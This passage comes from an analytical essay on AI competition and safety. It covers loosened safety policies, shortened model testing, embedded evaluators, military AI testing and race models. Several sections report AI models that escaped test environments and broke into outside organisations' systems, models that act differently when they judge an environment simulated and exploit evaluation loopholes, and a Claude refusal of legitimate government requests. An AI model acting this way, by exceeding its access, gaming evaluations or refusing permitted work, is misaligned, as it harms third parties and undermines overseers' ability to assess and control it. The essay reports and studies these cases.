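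A company can also loosen its rules for reasons unrelated to rivals. Anthropic has explained two such changes without mentioning competitors. In 2024, it raised the maximum interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six because it had found that frequent testing left staff too little time to improve their methods. In 2025, it stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders, saying that the models concerned didn't warrant that protection.

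The old policy was also becoming harder to follow. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite took effect, Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to show how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Even a company without rivals might have wanted to change a rule that was about to become demanding. The timing therefore makes it harder to verify that competition was the reason for the change, as Anthropic said, though it doesn't show that competition was an excuse.

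If competition is the real reason a company weakens its safety rules, it should cut the precautions that slow it down and keep those that take little time. It should also restore what it cut when its lead grows or its rivals become more careful. A company using competition as an excuse would find a new reason to keep the weaker rules. The second of Anthropic's conditional commitments could be a good test, since it would require a delay if all the relevant rivals had strong safety measures and Anthropic didn't.

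Support for regulation is a less reliable test. A company that is careless only because of its rivals should welcome a law that binds them all, and Amodei has asked for one. But a company might also support a law because it could comply more easily than smaller competitors. Stronger evidence would be a company supporting a rule that burdened it more than its rivals, or keeping a precaution after a competitor had gained customers by dropping it.

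## Whether racing weakens risk assessment

A company's safety rules protect people only if the company knows how dangerous its AI models are. A developer could respect every threshold in its framework and still take more risk than it meant to, because hurried or biased testing wrongly placed a model below a threshold. The formal models of racing can't show how often this happens, since they assume that competitors know the risks.

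### How competition could distort an estimate

Lack of time is the most obvious problem. A two-month test can't finish before a launch in two weeks, so the developer runs a shorter one or none. Some dangers take a long time to find. One person who tested GPT-4 before its 2023 release told the Financial Times that testers discovered some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, 2025).

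Competition can also make people reluctant to believe bad news, even if nobody lies. Staff who want to launch a model may look for flaws in a test that makes it seem dangerous but accept a reassuring result at once. Suppose a dangerous model fails a certain test 80% of the time. It has a 20% chance of passing if the developer runs the test once, but a 49% chance if the developer runs it up to three times and accepts the first pass. Staff have a stronger motive to ask for another run when a rival is close, because a failed test could then lose them customers as well as delay the launch by a few weeks.

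A developer that fears being copied has reasons to keep outsiders away from its unreleased models. Outside reviewers are useful because they don't share the developer's hopes and may not share its blind spots, but they can't help correct a mistake before launch if they don't see the model until afterwards. National security concerns can also keep outsiders away. *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), an executive order from June, provides for classified benchmarking of AI models. This may give officials better information, but independent researchers can't check tests they aren't allowed to see.

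Developers can misjudge risk even when they all take their time and assess it honestly. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group in which each member can take a step that affects everyone. Some members will underestimate the danger by chance, and whoever underestimates it most is the most likely to act. The group therefore acts more often than it should, even if all its members want what is best for everyone.

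Suppose a new kind of model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and five developers estimate that chance independently. Their estimates are right on average, but the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so about two thirds of estimates fall between 5% and 15%. The lowest of five draws from a normal distribution averages 1.163 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest estimate averages 10 − (1.163 × 5), or about 4.2%.

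If each developer goes ahead only when its own estimate is below 5%, any one of them has a 16% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%.

| Developers | Average of the lowest estimate | Chance that at least one estimate is below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 16% |
| 2 | 7.2% | 29% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 58% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 82% |

More accurate testing would make low estimates much less likely. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the lowest of five estimates would average 7.7%, and the chance that any of them fell below 5% would be about 3%. Pooling would also help, because the average of the five original estimates would be below 5% only about 1% of the time.

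The effect is smaller if the developers make the same mistakes. If shared assumptions caused half the variance in their errors, the lowest estimate would average 5.9%. But pooling estimates can't correct a mistake that everyone makes. For example, averaging the predictions of Castle Bravo's designers would not have revealed what lithium-7 would do.

This kind of selection depends on how many developers can act alone, so it would occur even if none of them were in a hurry. Racing makes it worse because hurried tests produce larger errors. Once the most optimistic developer has gone ahead, the others also have less reason to hold back, even if they still believe their own higher estimates of the risk. But an optimistic developer can move first only if it can build the system, so a low estimate at a company far behind the leaders does little harm.

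Rivalry could also improve risk assessment. Competitors have a motive to find and publicise faults in a company's models, which gives the company a reason to find them first. But this works best for faults that outsiders can see in a released product, and it does little to reveal dangers that arise while a company is still training or testing a model.

### Testing time

The best-known evidence that testing has become shorter comes from the Financial Times, which reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, down from several months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. The newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the testing, and it linked the change to pressure to launch quickly and stay competitive. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing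 more efficient, partly by automating it.

That reply is partly right. A program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, which would take people weeks, so a short testing period could now include more tests than a long one did a few years ago. But automated tests mostly cover dangers that somebody has already thought of. People need time to explore a model, notice something odd and follow it up, and this work is the most likely to be lost when a company cuts testing from months to days.

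Frequent testing can also interfere with good testing, as Anthropic found when it tested its models every three months. In 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. This meant fewer tests but may have improved its risk estimates, so a drop in the number of tests doesn't necessarily mean that a company has become less careful. The episode still gives some support to the worry that racing weakens risk assessment, because staff will struggle to develop better tests if new models arrive faster than they can examine the old ones.

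More direct evidence appeared in September 2026. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which two OpenAI employees told top executives that nobody was properly monitoring the company's newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same investigation, reports that the employees said OpenAI added no further safeguards. An OpenAI spokesman told the Times that the company took every safety concern seriously, had slowed some of its AI development and was strengthening its research and testing. OpenAI also paused the release of GPT-6.1.

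Of the public evidence, the emails come closest to showing that a developer put speed ahead of assessment. They show that a deadline mattered, but not that it was a response to a rival. Companies rarely publish how long testers had with each model, so outsiders can't tell whether testing periods kept shrinking after 2025 or whether OpenAI's slowdown has lengthened them.

### Late and missing reports

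Developers have also released models without the safety reports they had promised. TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) reported that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document that describes a model and its safety tests. Google said the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. It published a model card about three weeks after the launch.

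OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that other companies had published their safety reports months late or not at all. Miranda Bogen, who directs an AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, complained to them that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" to avoid publishing evaluations of powerful new models.

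When a company doesn't publish a report on its tests, others can't check them, though the company may still have run them. It also has less reason to test thoroughly, since staff take more care over work that critics will read. Competition is probably part of the reason reports come late. A company can launch a model before the report is finished, and if it waits, it can't win back customers who choose a rival in the meantime.

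California's disclosure law now requires large developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a new frontier model, which makes it harder to release a model first and report on it later. The law doesn't specify how good the tests must be, and companies can still dispute which models it covers.

In April 2025, OpenAI also stopped assessing before release whether its models could manipulate people, for example in an election. It said it would instead rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people used the models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, also criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models that someone has trained further for a particular purpose. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with Californian and European rules. The framework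 covers how the company assesses and mitigates several risks, including harmful manipulation. Regulation seems to have led OpenAI to return to a risk it had chosen to play down, although including a risk in a framework does not mean testing every model for it.

Companies under similar pressure differ widely in how careful they are. For the December 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute had independent experts grade eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while the other five, including Meta and xAI, received a D or D−. The grades cover much more than testing and are now a year old, but they count against the idea that competition forces every developer down to the same level. They are also consistent with companies taking less care when they are trying to catch up, although the leaders may do better because they have more money and safety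 staff.

### Tests that reached real systems

A badly run test can itself do damage, as several companies learned in 2026. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and Google each disclosed a similar incident.

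Anthropic explained its four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned, though it found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

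These failures suggest that more testing doesn't always mean more safety. To find out whether a model can attack computer systems, a developer has to let it try, which is safe only if the model can't reach real systems. A developer that runs more tests without checking its test environments exposes other people to more danger. It may also misread the results, because a model may behave differently when it classifies its environment as simulated rather than real.

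At OpenAI, employees warned about monitoring, executives cited the release schedule in response, and months later models escaped from their tests. We would expect this sequence if racing had weakened risk assessment. But the reporting doesn't establish that the monitoring the employees wanted would have stopped the models or delayed the launch. It also doesn't show why OpenAI chose its release date. Even a company without competitors has deadlines, especially if it has promised investors rapid growth.

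There is less reason to blame haste at the other companies. Anthropic attributed its incidents to a faulty configuration, which can happen in unhurried projects too, and to the models' own behaviour. No public evidence shows that its staff skipped a check to save time.

Four companies had similar incidents within a short period. The main reason was probably that by 2026 models had become good enough at hacking to turn a small mistake into a real intrusion. The same faulty connection might have had no consequences with a model from 2024. Competition is a less likely explanation for the timing, because the companies had been racing for years, but haste may help to explain why they hadn't secured their test environments in advance, even though they could see their models becoming more capable.

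According to the Chinese summary, OpenAI had more incidents that staff classified as concerning than the other companies. In over a dozen cases, its systems tried to break into organisations without being told to. This suggests that something specific to OpenAI mattered, as well as the pressure that all the companies share. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, blamed poor security and a sloppy training process that made models prone to such behaviour, but added that other companies weren't much better. The counts may not be comparable, though, because a company that looks harder for incidents or classifies them more strictly will report more.

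### Other explanations for weak assessment

Some tests are poor because nobody knows how to design better ones. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn defended OpenAI's decision on persuasion, partly on the grounds that this danger is hard to evaluate before release. Testing a model on a few hundred volunteers might be a poor way to predict what it could do in an election. If that is right, OpenAI gave up a weak test, and a slower company might have done the same.

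Models are also becoming harder to test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now more often distinguish between tests and real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A good result therefore reassures developers less than it used to. Anthropic also found it difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a research-automation threshold.

These explanations work best for tests that would require new science, and badly for precautions that a company already knew how to take. OpenAI didn't need new science to write a report on GPT-4.1. It monitored its models more closely after the Hugging Face breach, so it evidently could have done so earlier, and something other than ignorance had stopped it.

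Ordinary cost-cutting could have been enough to weaken risk assessment without any race. Testing takes skilled staff and computing power that a company could use on its product, and even a developer with no rivals bears only part of the harm that testing would prevent. It might also prefer not to look closely for dangers, since finding one could force it to delay a launch or pay for expensive safeguards.

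The history of OpenAI's internal security fits both explanations. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports, citing five people familiar with the matter, that some staff were raising concerns before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, so lax security predates the most intense phase of the race. But some of those who spoke to the company's leaders concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security. These concerns were mainly about outsiders stealing information, not about testing models, so they are better evidence of the company's priorities than of the quality of its risk estimates.

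Racing could weaken risk assessment in two ways. First, competition could make companies cut tests they would otherwise run. The evidence for this is suggestive at OpenAI and thin elsewhere. Second, racing could make models advance faster than anyone can learn to assess them, even if every company expanded its testing each year. This is more plausible, because researchers need time to invent tests and work out what the results mean, and faster development leaves the whole field less time to do so. But competition is only one reason for the speed. Developers would probably move quickly without it, since better models bring in revenue and increasingly help to build their successors.

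### More outside scrutiny

Competing AI developers have expanded their risk assessment in several respects, which suggests that racing does not always weaken it. Anthropic's policy now requires risk reports in which the company must justify its decisions. Anthropic has also let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI has made similar arrangements.

Amodei proposed in September that developers give embedded evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received it. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. It can't veto the METR evaluators' reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Evaluators with this access can look at how staff conduct tests and interpret the results, whereas an outsider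 with a copy of the finished model can only test it again. Embedded evaluators may also hear about a problem before the company has decided whether to take it seriously.

In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. How useful the assessments are will depend on how often OpenAI uses those powers. A two-month delay could make a critical report irrelevant if OpenAI launches the model in the meantime.

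OpenAI acted about a month after Anthropic, as we would expect in a race to the top. But its decision could also be a response to the agreement both companies had just signed, which called for outside evaluation, or to the heavy criticism OpenAI was facing for its test incidents.

That agreement was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia on 29 September 2026. It covers companies that train and deploy frontier models. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its text, which sets out four layers of control:

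1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. They should also ensure that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
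4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The Accord leaves open turning its measures into law, but Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

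On paper, the Accord addresses several ways competition can distort risk estimates. An outside evaluator has less reason than the product team to explain away bad news. A board committee can hear about problems that executives would rather ignore. Because the main American rivals all made the same commitment, each has less reason to fear that testing will put it at a disadvantage.

However, the outside evaluator only assesses whether controls operate "as intended", so a company with weak controls that worked as planned could pass. The four layers set no minimum testing period and no limit on acceptable danger. They also don't require a company to postpone a launch while it investigates a problem. Amodei says the Accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluation, but the text calls only for a company to "partner with" an auditor or evaluator, which could mean much less access than METR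 has at Anthropic.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* calls the safeguards sensible but argues that nothing compels companies to adopt them. It argues that a pledge won't slow companies down as long as they gain more from racing ahead than from avoiding safety failures. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety.

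Two months is too short to judge whether the Accord has improved testing. The embedded evaluators are stronger evidence that assessment has grown, because they are named people with real access. Even so, most of this growth came after models had broken into real systems and while lawmakers were taking an interest. It shows that competitors can assess risk more thoroughly when they have a reason to, but that reason may not have been competition.

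Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market debut until it could "make confident safety decisions". He seems to think that public shareholders could make such decisions harder. At the same time, Basu notes, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also expect a return. Investors would apply pressure even without a close rival, but fear of losing the race probably makes them less patient.

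### Who can object, and when

A company could estimate a danger accurately and still decide badly because nobody with doubts had a real chance to influence the decision. Deliberation is therefore separate from assessment, and it depends on who learns the results, whether they can object, and whether there is time to act on their objections.

The two OpenAI employees wrote to top executives and received an answer, but they had no way to stop the tests or force someone else to review the decision. According to the Chinese summary, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and Altman wasn't closely involved. Brockman also signed the Accord for OpenAI.

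The Accord's board committee could give such employees another route, since the internal teams would report to directors as well as managers. But Reuters found that OpenAI staff had already taken their security concerns to the board and the company's leaders, and some still came away thinking that competition mattered more. A board that hears about a problem may share the executives' view of how much losing to a rival would hurt the company. None of the four layers gives the internal team, the auditor or the board committee explicit power to block a launch.

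Rushing weakens objections even in a company that welcomes them. An employee who notices something strange in a model may need several weeks to gather convincing evidence. If the launch is three days away, managers have to decide whether to delay it because of a suspicion, and most will want to keep to the schedule.

The public usually has even less time. A company that tests a model for three months and publishes the results on launch day may have assessed it well, but outsiders can comment only after the decision to release it. OpenAI had already adopted its new approach to persuasion when critics responded to it in April 2025. Google had not published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro when the model came out. Publishing a draft assessment a month before launch would let outside experts find errors while the developer could still correct them. It would also show rivals what was coming, which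 is one reason a company in a close race might refuse.

Investors sometimes get a warning before everyone else does. In a draft share prospectus that leaked in September, Anthropic cautioned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Potential investors could weigh that risk against the expected profits and decide not to buy, but the public would bear the same risk whether or not they bought shares.

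## Speed and testing in military AI

Armed forces have stronger reasons to hurry than companies do, because losing a war is harder to recover from than losing ground to a competitor. They also have a long-established system of independent testing, which AI companies lack. In the United States, an office separate from the weapons programmes judges whether their weapons work, and Congress's auditors check on that office. This makes it easier to see whether a desire for speed affects how carefully an organisation looks for danger.

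### How armed forces test a weapon

American weapons go through two main kinds of test. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a design meets its specifications while they can still change it. In operational testing, which comes later, ordinary troops use the weapon in simulated combat, and the manufacturer's staff can take part only as much as they would in a real war.

*Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University, sets out the rules for programmes that the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees. The director must approve each test plan in writing. Before a programme can move beyond small-scale production, the director must report to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

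These tests are most useful when a weapon's behaviour in one situation predicts its behaviour in similar ones. A shell that flies 20 kilometres on both a cold day and a hot day will fly about as far on a mild one. Systems that learn from data are less predictable. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that small changes in input can alter a model's output, and that testers often can't tell how a model reached its answer. It says comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

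The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) notes that training a system twice on the same data can produce two different models. Testers must therefore hold back a set of test data that the developers never see, so that nobody can tune a model to pass. They must also continue testing after the system enters service, because updates or new surroundings can change how well it works.

Frequent updates make testing harder. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, an army needs about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure, which takes a month at 100 trials a day. If the supplier then replaces the model, those trials are only weak evidence about the new one. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real combat, where an enemy will look for situations that the testers missed.

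Better methods can reduce the conflict between speed and testing. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends adapting test safety rules to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, because if an uncrewed aircraft crashes in a test, no pilot dies. But it cautions that a model's technical scores may not match its performance in operations, so running more automated tests isn't enough.

The Pentagon's manual, issued in December 2024, excluded generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, because the procedures for testing it weren't mature. The guidebook, published two months later, left generative AI to a future edition. The Pentagon has since made such models central to its plans.

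### Scharre's warning and the case for reliability

The defence analyst Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there is no arms race in military AI. By his definition, an arms race requires military spending to grow abnormally fast, and he cited a Bloomberg Government estimate that AI research and development received only about 0.7% of the American defence budget in 2020. But he argued that believing in a race was itself dangerous, since it could lead armed forces to cut corners on testing and field unsafe systems early. He also feared that each side would automate more of its decisions to keep up with the other, until combat moved too fast for people to control.

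Scharre's main example of cutting corners is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. The programme planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow effect but ran only 33 because of schedule pressure. In April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 people. The case shows that a military organisation will skip tests that protect its own troops. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so the case doesn't show that rivalry was the cause. To apply it to rivalry, Scharre has to assume that fear of a rival creates the same kind of pressure.

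Scharre himself gives the main reason to doubt that armed forces will field unsafe AI. Commanders want weapons they can trust and control, and military equipment is often sturdier than the civilian version. An unreliable weapon can lose a battle or kill the troops using it, so competition with a capable enemy is also a reason to test weapons well. On this view, an army that rushes an unreliable system into service weakens itself, and its rivals have no reason to copy it.

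This argument works better when commanders find out about failures and have time to fix them. In peacetime they usually have time, since an army loses little by spending another year on a new drone that picks the wrong target one time in ten. But peacetime forces rarely get realistic feedback, as Scharre points out, so a fault may go unnoticed for years. Officials may also get more credit for delivering a system on time than for discovering that it doesn't work.

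Commanders in a war learn quickly which equipment fails, but they have less time to fix it. An army that is losing troops because it has too few drones may reasonably use faulty ones, since delay also kills soldiers. Scharre expects the danger of cutting corners to be especially high in wartime. Armed forces accept many accidents even in normal times. By his figures, accidents caused nearly 32% of American service members' deaths between 2006 and 2020.

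The reliability argument is weakest when failures stay hidden or harm other people. If software wrongly labels a house as an enemy post and an aircraft destroys it, the commander may record a success unless somebody investigates. A warning system could pass every exercise and fail only once, by giving a wrong reading in an unusual crisis. Commanders have good reason to fix faults that kill their own soldiers, but they may trust a weapon just as much after a fault kills foreign civilians.

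### Speed in American policy

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, set out its AI strategy in January 2026. Its head, Pete Hegseth, described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

In AI research, alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth didn't define the word, and in a memo about bureaucracy it could also mean agreement between offices. But his other instructions also favour speed:

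- The military should be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and this should be a primary criterion for choosing suppliers.
- Officials should remove "blockers" in several areas, including testing and certification, and weigh risks "as if we were at war".
- A board should meet monthly to remove barriers, with the power to waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.

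This is unusually direct evidence that a state will accept more risk because it believes it is in a race. Company leaders tend to say they regret competitive pressure, whereas Hegseth told his staff to act on it. But he decided that one risk outweighed the other without publishing an estimate of either.

The Pentagon has a reasonable case for moving faster. It can take decades to field a weapon, and an outdated model may be less reliable than its replacement. Part of the strategy also covers office work, where mistakes matter less. One project gives leading AI models to three million military and civilian staff. But another uses AI agents for tasks ranging from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The public strategy applies the same 30-day goal to both projects, although a mistake in the second could kill people.

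Hegseth had already cut the office that oversees operational testing. Congress created it in 1983, after failures such as the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. In May 2025 he ordered it cut to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and ended its contractor support. In the order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing the delivery of weapons and promised savings of more than $300 million a year. A Pentagon spokesman said the change would give the armed services greater trust (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel*).

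*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, lists 89 authorised civilian posts at the testing office before the cut, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. A defence official told DefenseScoop that 82 civilians and 12 military staff worked there before the cut, while a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) puts the authorised civilian posts at 126. On any of these counts, the testing office lost more than half its civilian posts at first and has regained only some of them.

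The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had to cover more programmes or unfamiliar kinds of warfare, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months when a contractor's work stopped.

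Hegseth's order favors speed over independent assessment, but it doesn't mention China or any other rival. The administration was cutting staff across the government and might have made the same cut without a race. The AI strategy is better evidence about racing because Hegseth gave competition as his reason in it.

The new board still can't waive a test that a statute requires, so a new fighter aircraft needs operational testing before full production. A commercial model that the military replaces every month has no equivalent stage, so it can more easily reach users with little independent testing. Weapons can also take quicker routes, including one for rapid prototyping and fielding that staff at the testing office worried the services could use to avoid some tests. According to the letter from Warren and other members of Congress, the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 efforts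 on that route in February 2026.

### China's military and what outsiders can't see

Chinese military writers have also thought about losing control. Scharre cites a 2016 article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College when discussing a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found that Chinese defence experts saw serious technical obstacles to using AI in war and doubted whether the systems would be trustworthy. These writers don't set policy, and some may stress problems to get money to solve them. Still, their articles are evidence against the idea that the Chinese military sees only the benefits of AI.

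China's leaders also want speed. In his report to the Communist Party congress in October 2022, Xi Jinping called for faster development of uncrewed and intelligent combat forces. His call, like Hegseth's strategy, is evidence of ambition, but it doesn't show whether Chinese engineers have shortened or skipped any tests.

American officials often assume that Russia and China test military AI less carefully than the United States does. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, predicted that Russia and China would probably field AI systems with "less rigorous" testing than American ones. Scharre thinks both countries care less about safety than the United States does. Neither judgement rests on published test records, and Americans who want to move faster have a reason to believe them. A Chinese analyst could now make a similar argument about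 the United States by quoting Hegseth's strategy and citing the cuts to the testing office.

The United States is not necessarily more reckless than China just because more of its shortcuts are public. The American evidence comes largely from auditors, courts and members of Congress. Outsiders have nothing comparable for China's weapons programmes, so a Chinese testing office could have lost most of its staff without anyone abroad finding out.

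The American record also has large gaps. Hegseth's strategy has classified annexes, and by the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had removed the testing office's unclassified annual reports from its website. Outsiders can't tell how often AI systems have failed in military operations, or how often commanders have rejected one as unreliable. Those figures would be the most useful evidence for deciding between Scharre's warning and the reliability argument.

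### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Suppliers could provide another check, since they know their own models' weaknesses. Anthropic tried to do so in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked it to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, its AI model, on a new military platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

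Amodei's objection to autonomous warfare was partly about reliability. He told the Pentagon that the company had proposed its limits because it understood how its models behave and fail, not to second-guess military operations. The Pentagon argued that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto lawful operations. There is a good democratic argument for this, because voters can remove a government but not the head of a company. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it switch to another supplier.

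On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that the company is both a danger to national security and essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally applied the label.

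Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts, which reached different conclusions under different laws. In August, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

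On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree.

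Anthropic's refusal is evidence that competition does not make every company give up its limits. The company risked an agreement worth up to $200 million, and much other business, while rivals were ready to replace it. But it had already given up most of its restrictions, and its policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations.

The dispute also shows how little bargaining power one supplier has. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised the concerns Anthropic did. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, compel a company to drop them, or use a worse model. When several good models are available, one company's refusal mostly changes who gets the contract. Anthropic had some bargaining power because its models were good. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities",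 and the government was still discussing work with the company on its new Mythos model in August. The appeals ruling weakens that power, because a company that refuses now risks being given a damaging label as well as losing the sale.

Even if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits, the company could not have enforced them, because they existed only in the contract and Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude. It could have trained the model to refuse certain tasks, but commanders would worry about exactly that kind of refusal. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic quickly helped to fix the problem, but the government's lawyers repeatedly brought up the incident in court. In combat there might be no time to call the supplier, so troops could see a refusal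 that Anthropic considered a safeguard as another way for the system to fail.

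## Whether openness reduces the danger

Secrecy makes military AI hard to judge from outside, and it also leaves AI companies guessing about one another. Openness might therefore seem an obvious remedy for racing, but developers can be open about very different things. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which should be closed. Four kinds of openness matter for a race:

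- **Capabilities:** how good a developer's systems are. This affects how hard its rivals think they have to push.
- **Methods and weights:** the code, the research ideas and the trained numbers that make up a model. These affect how long a leader can stay ahead.
- **Safety techniques:** ways to make a system less dangerous. These affect how much precautions cost.
- **Incidents and risk assessments:** what went wrong and what the tests found. These affect how accurately everyone judges the danger.

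### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

In the basic model of a race, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens if each team knows only its own capability (private knowledge) and if every team knows everyone's (public knowledge). With two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity | No knowledge | Private knowledge | Public knowledge |
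|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Private knowledge is dangerous because a team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions, which rarely matter since it will probably lose. With two teams, each sets its safety level at its capability divided by 1 + *e*, up to a maximum of 1. In the first row, a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.1. Even the strongest possible team chooses only 0.5, because its rival might be almost as strong.

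With public knowledge, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, again up to 1. A lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3 when the enmity is 1, but 0.6 when it is 0.5. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can take every precaution once its lead reaches 0.5, because overtaking it would require more risk than the laggard thinks winning is worth. This is why public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in the second row.

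In the third row, capability matters more, and public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. If teams know only their own capability, a strong team is careful and usually wins, so the danger is high only when both teams are weak. If they also know each other's capability, the danger is high whenever they are close in capability. Two randomly chosen teams have about a 6% chance of both being in the bottom quarter of the range, but a 44% chance of being within a quarter of the range of each other.

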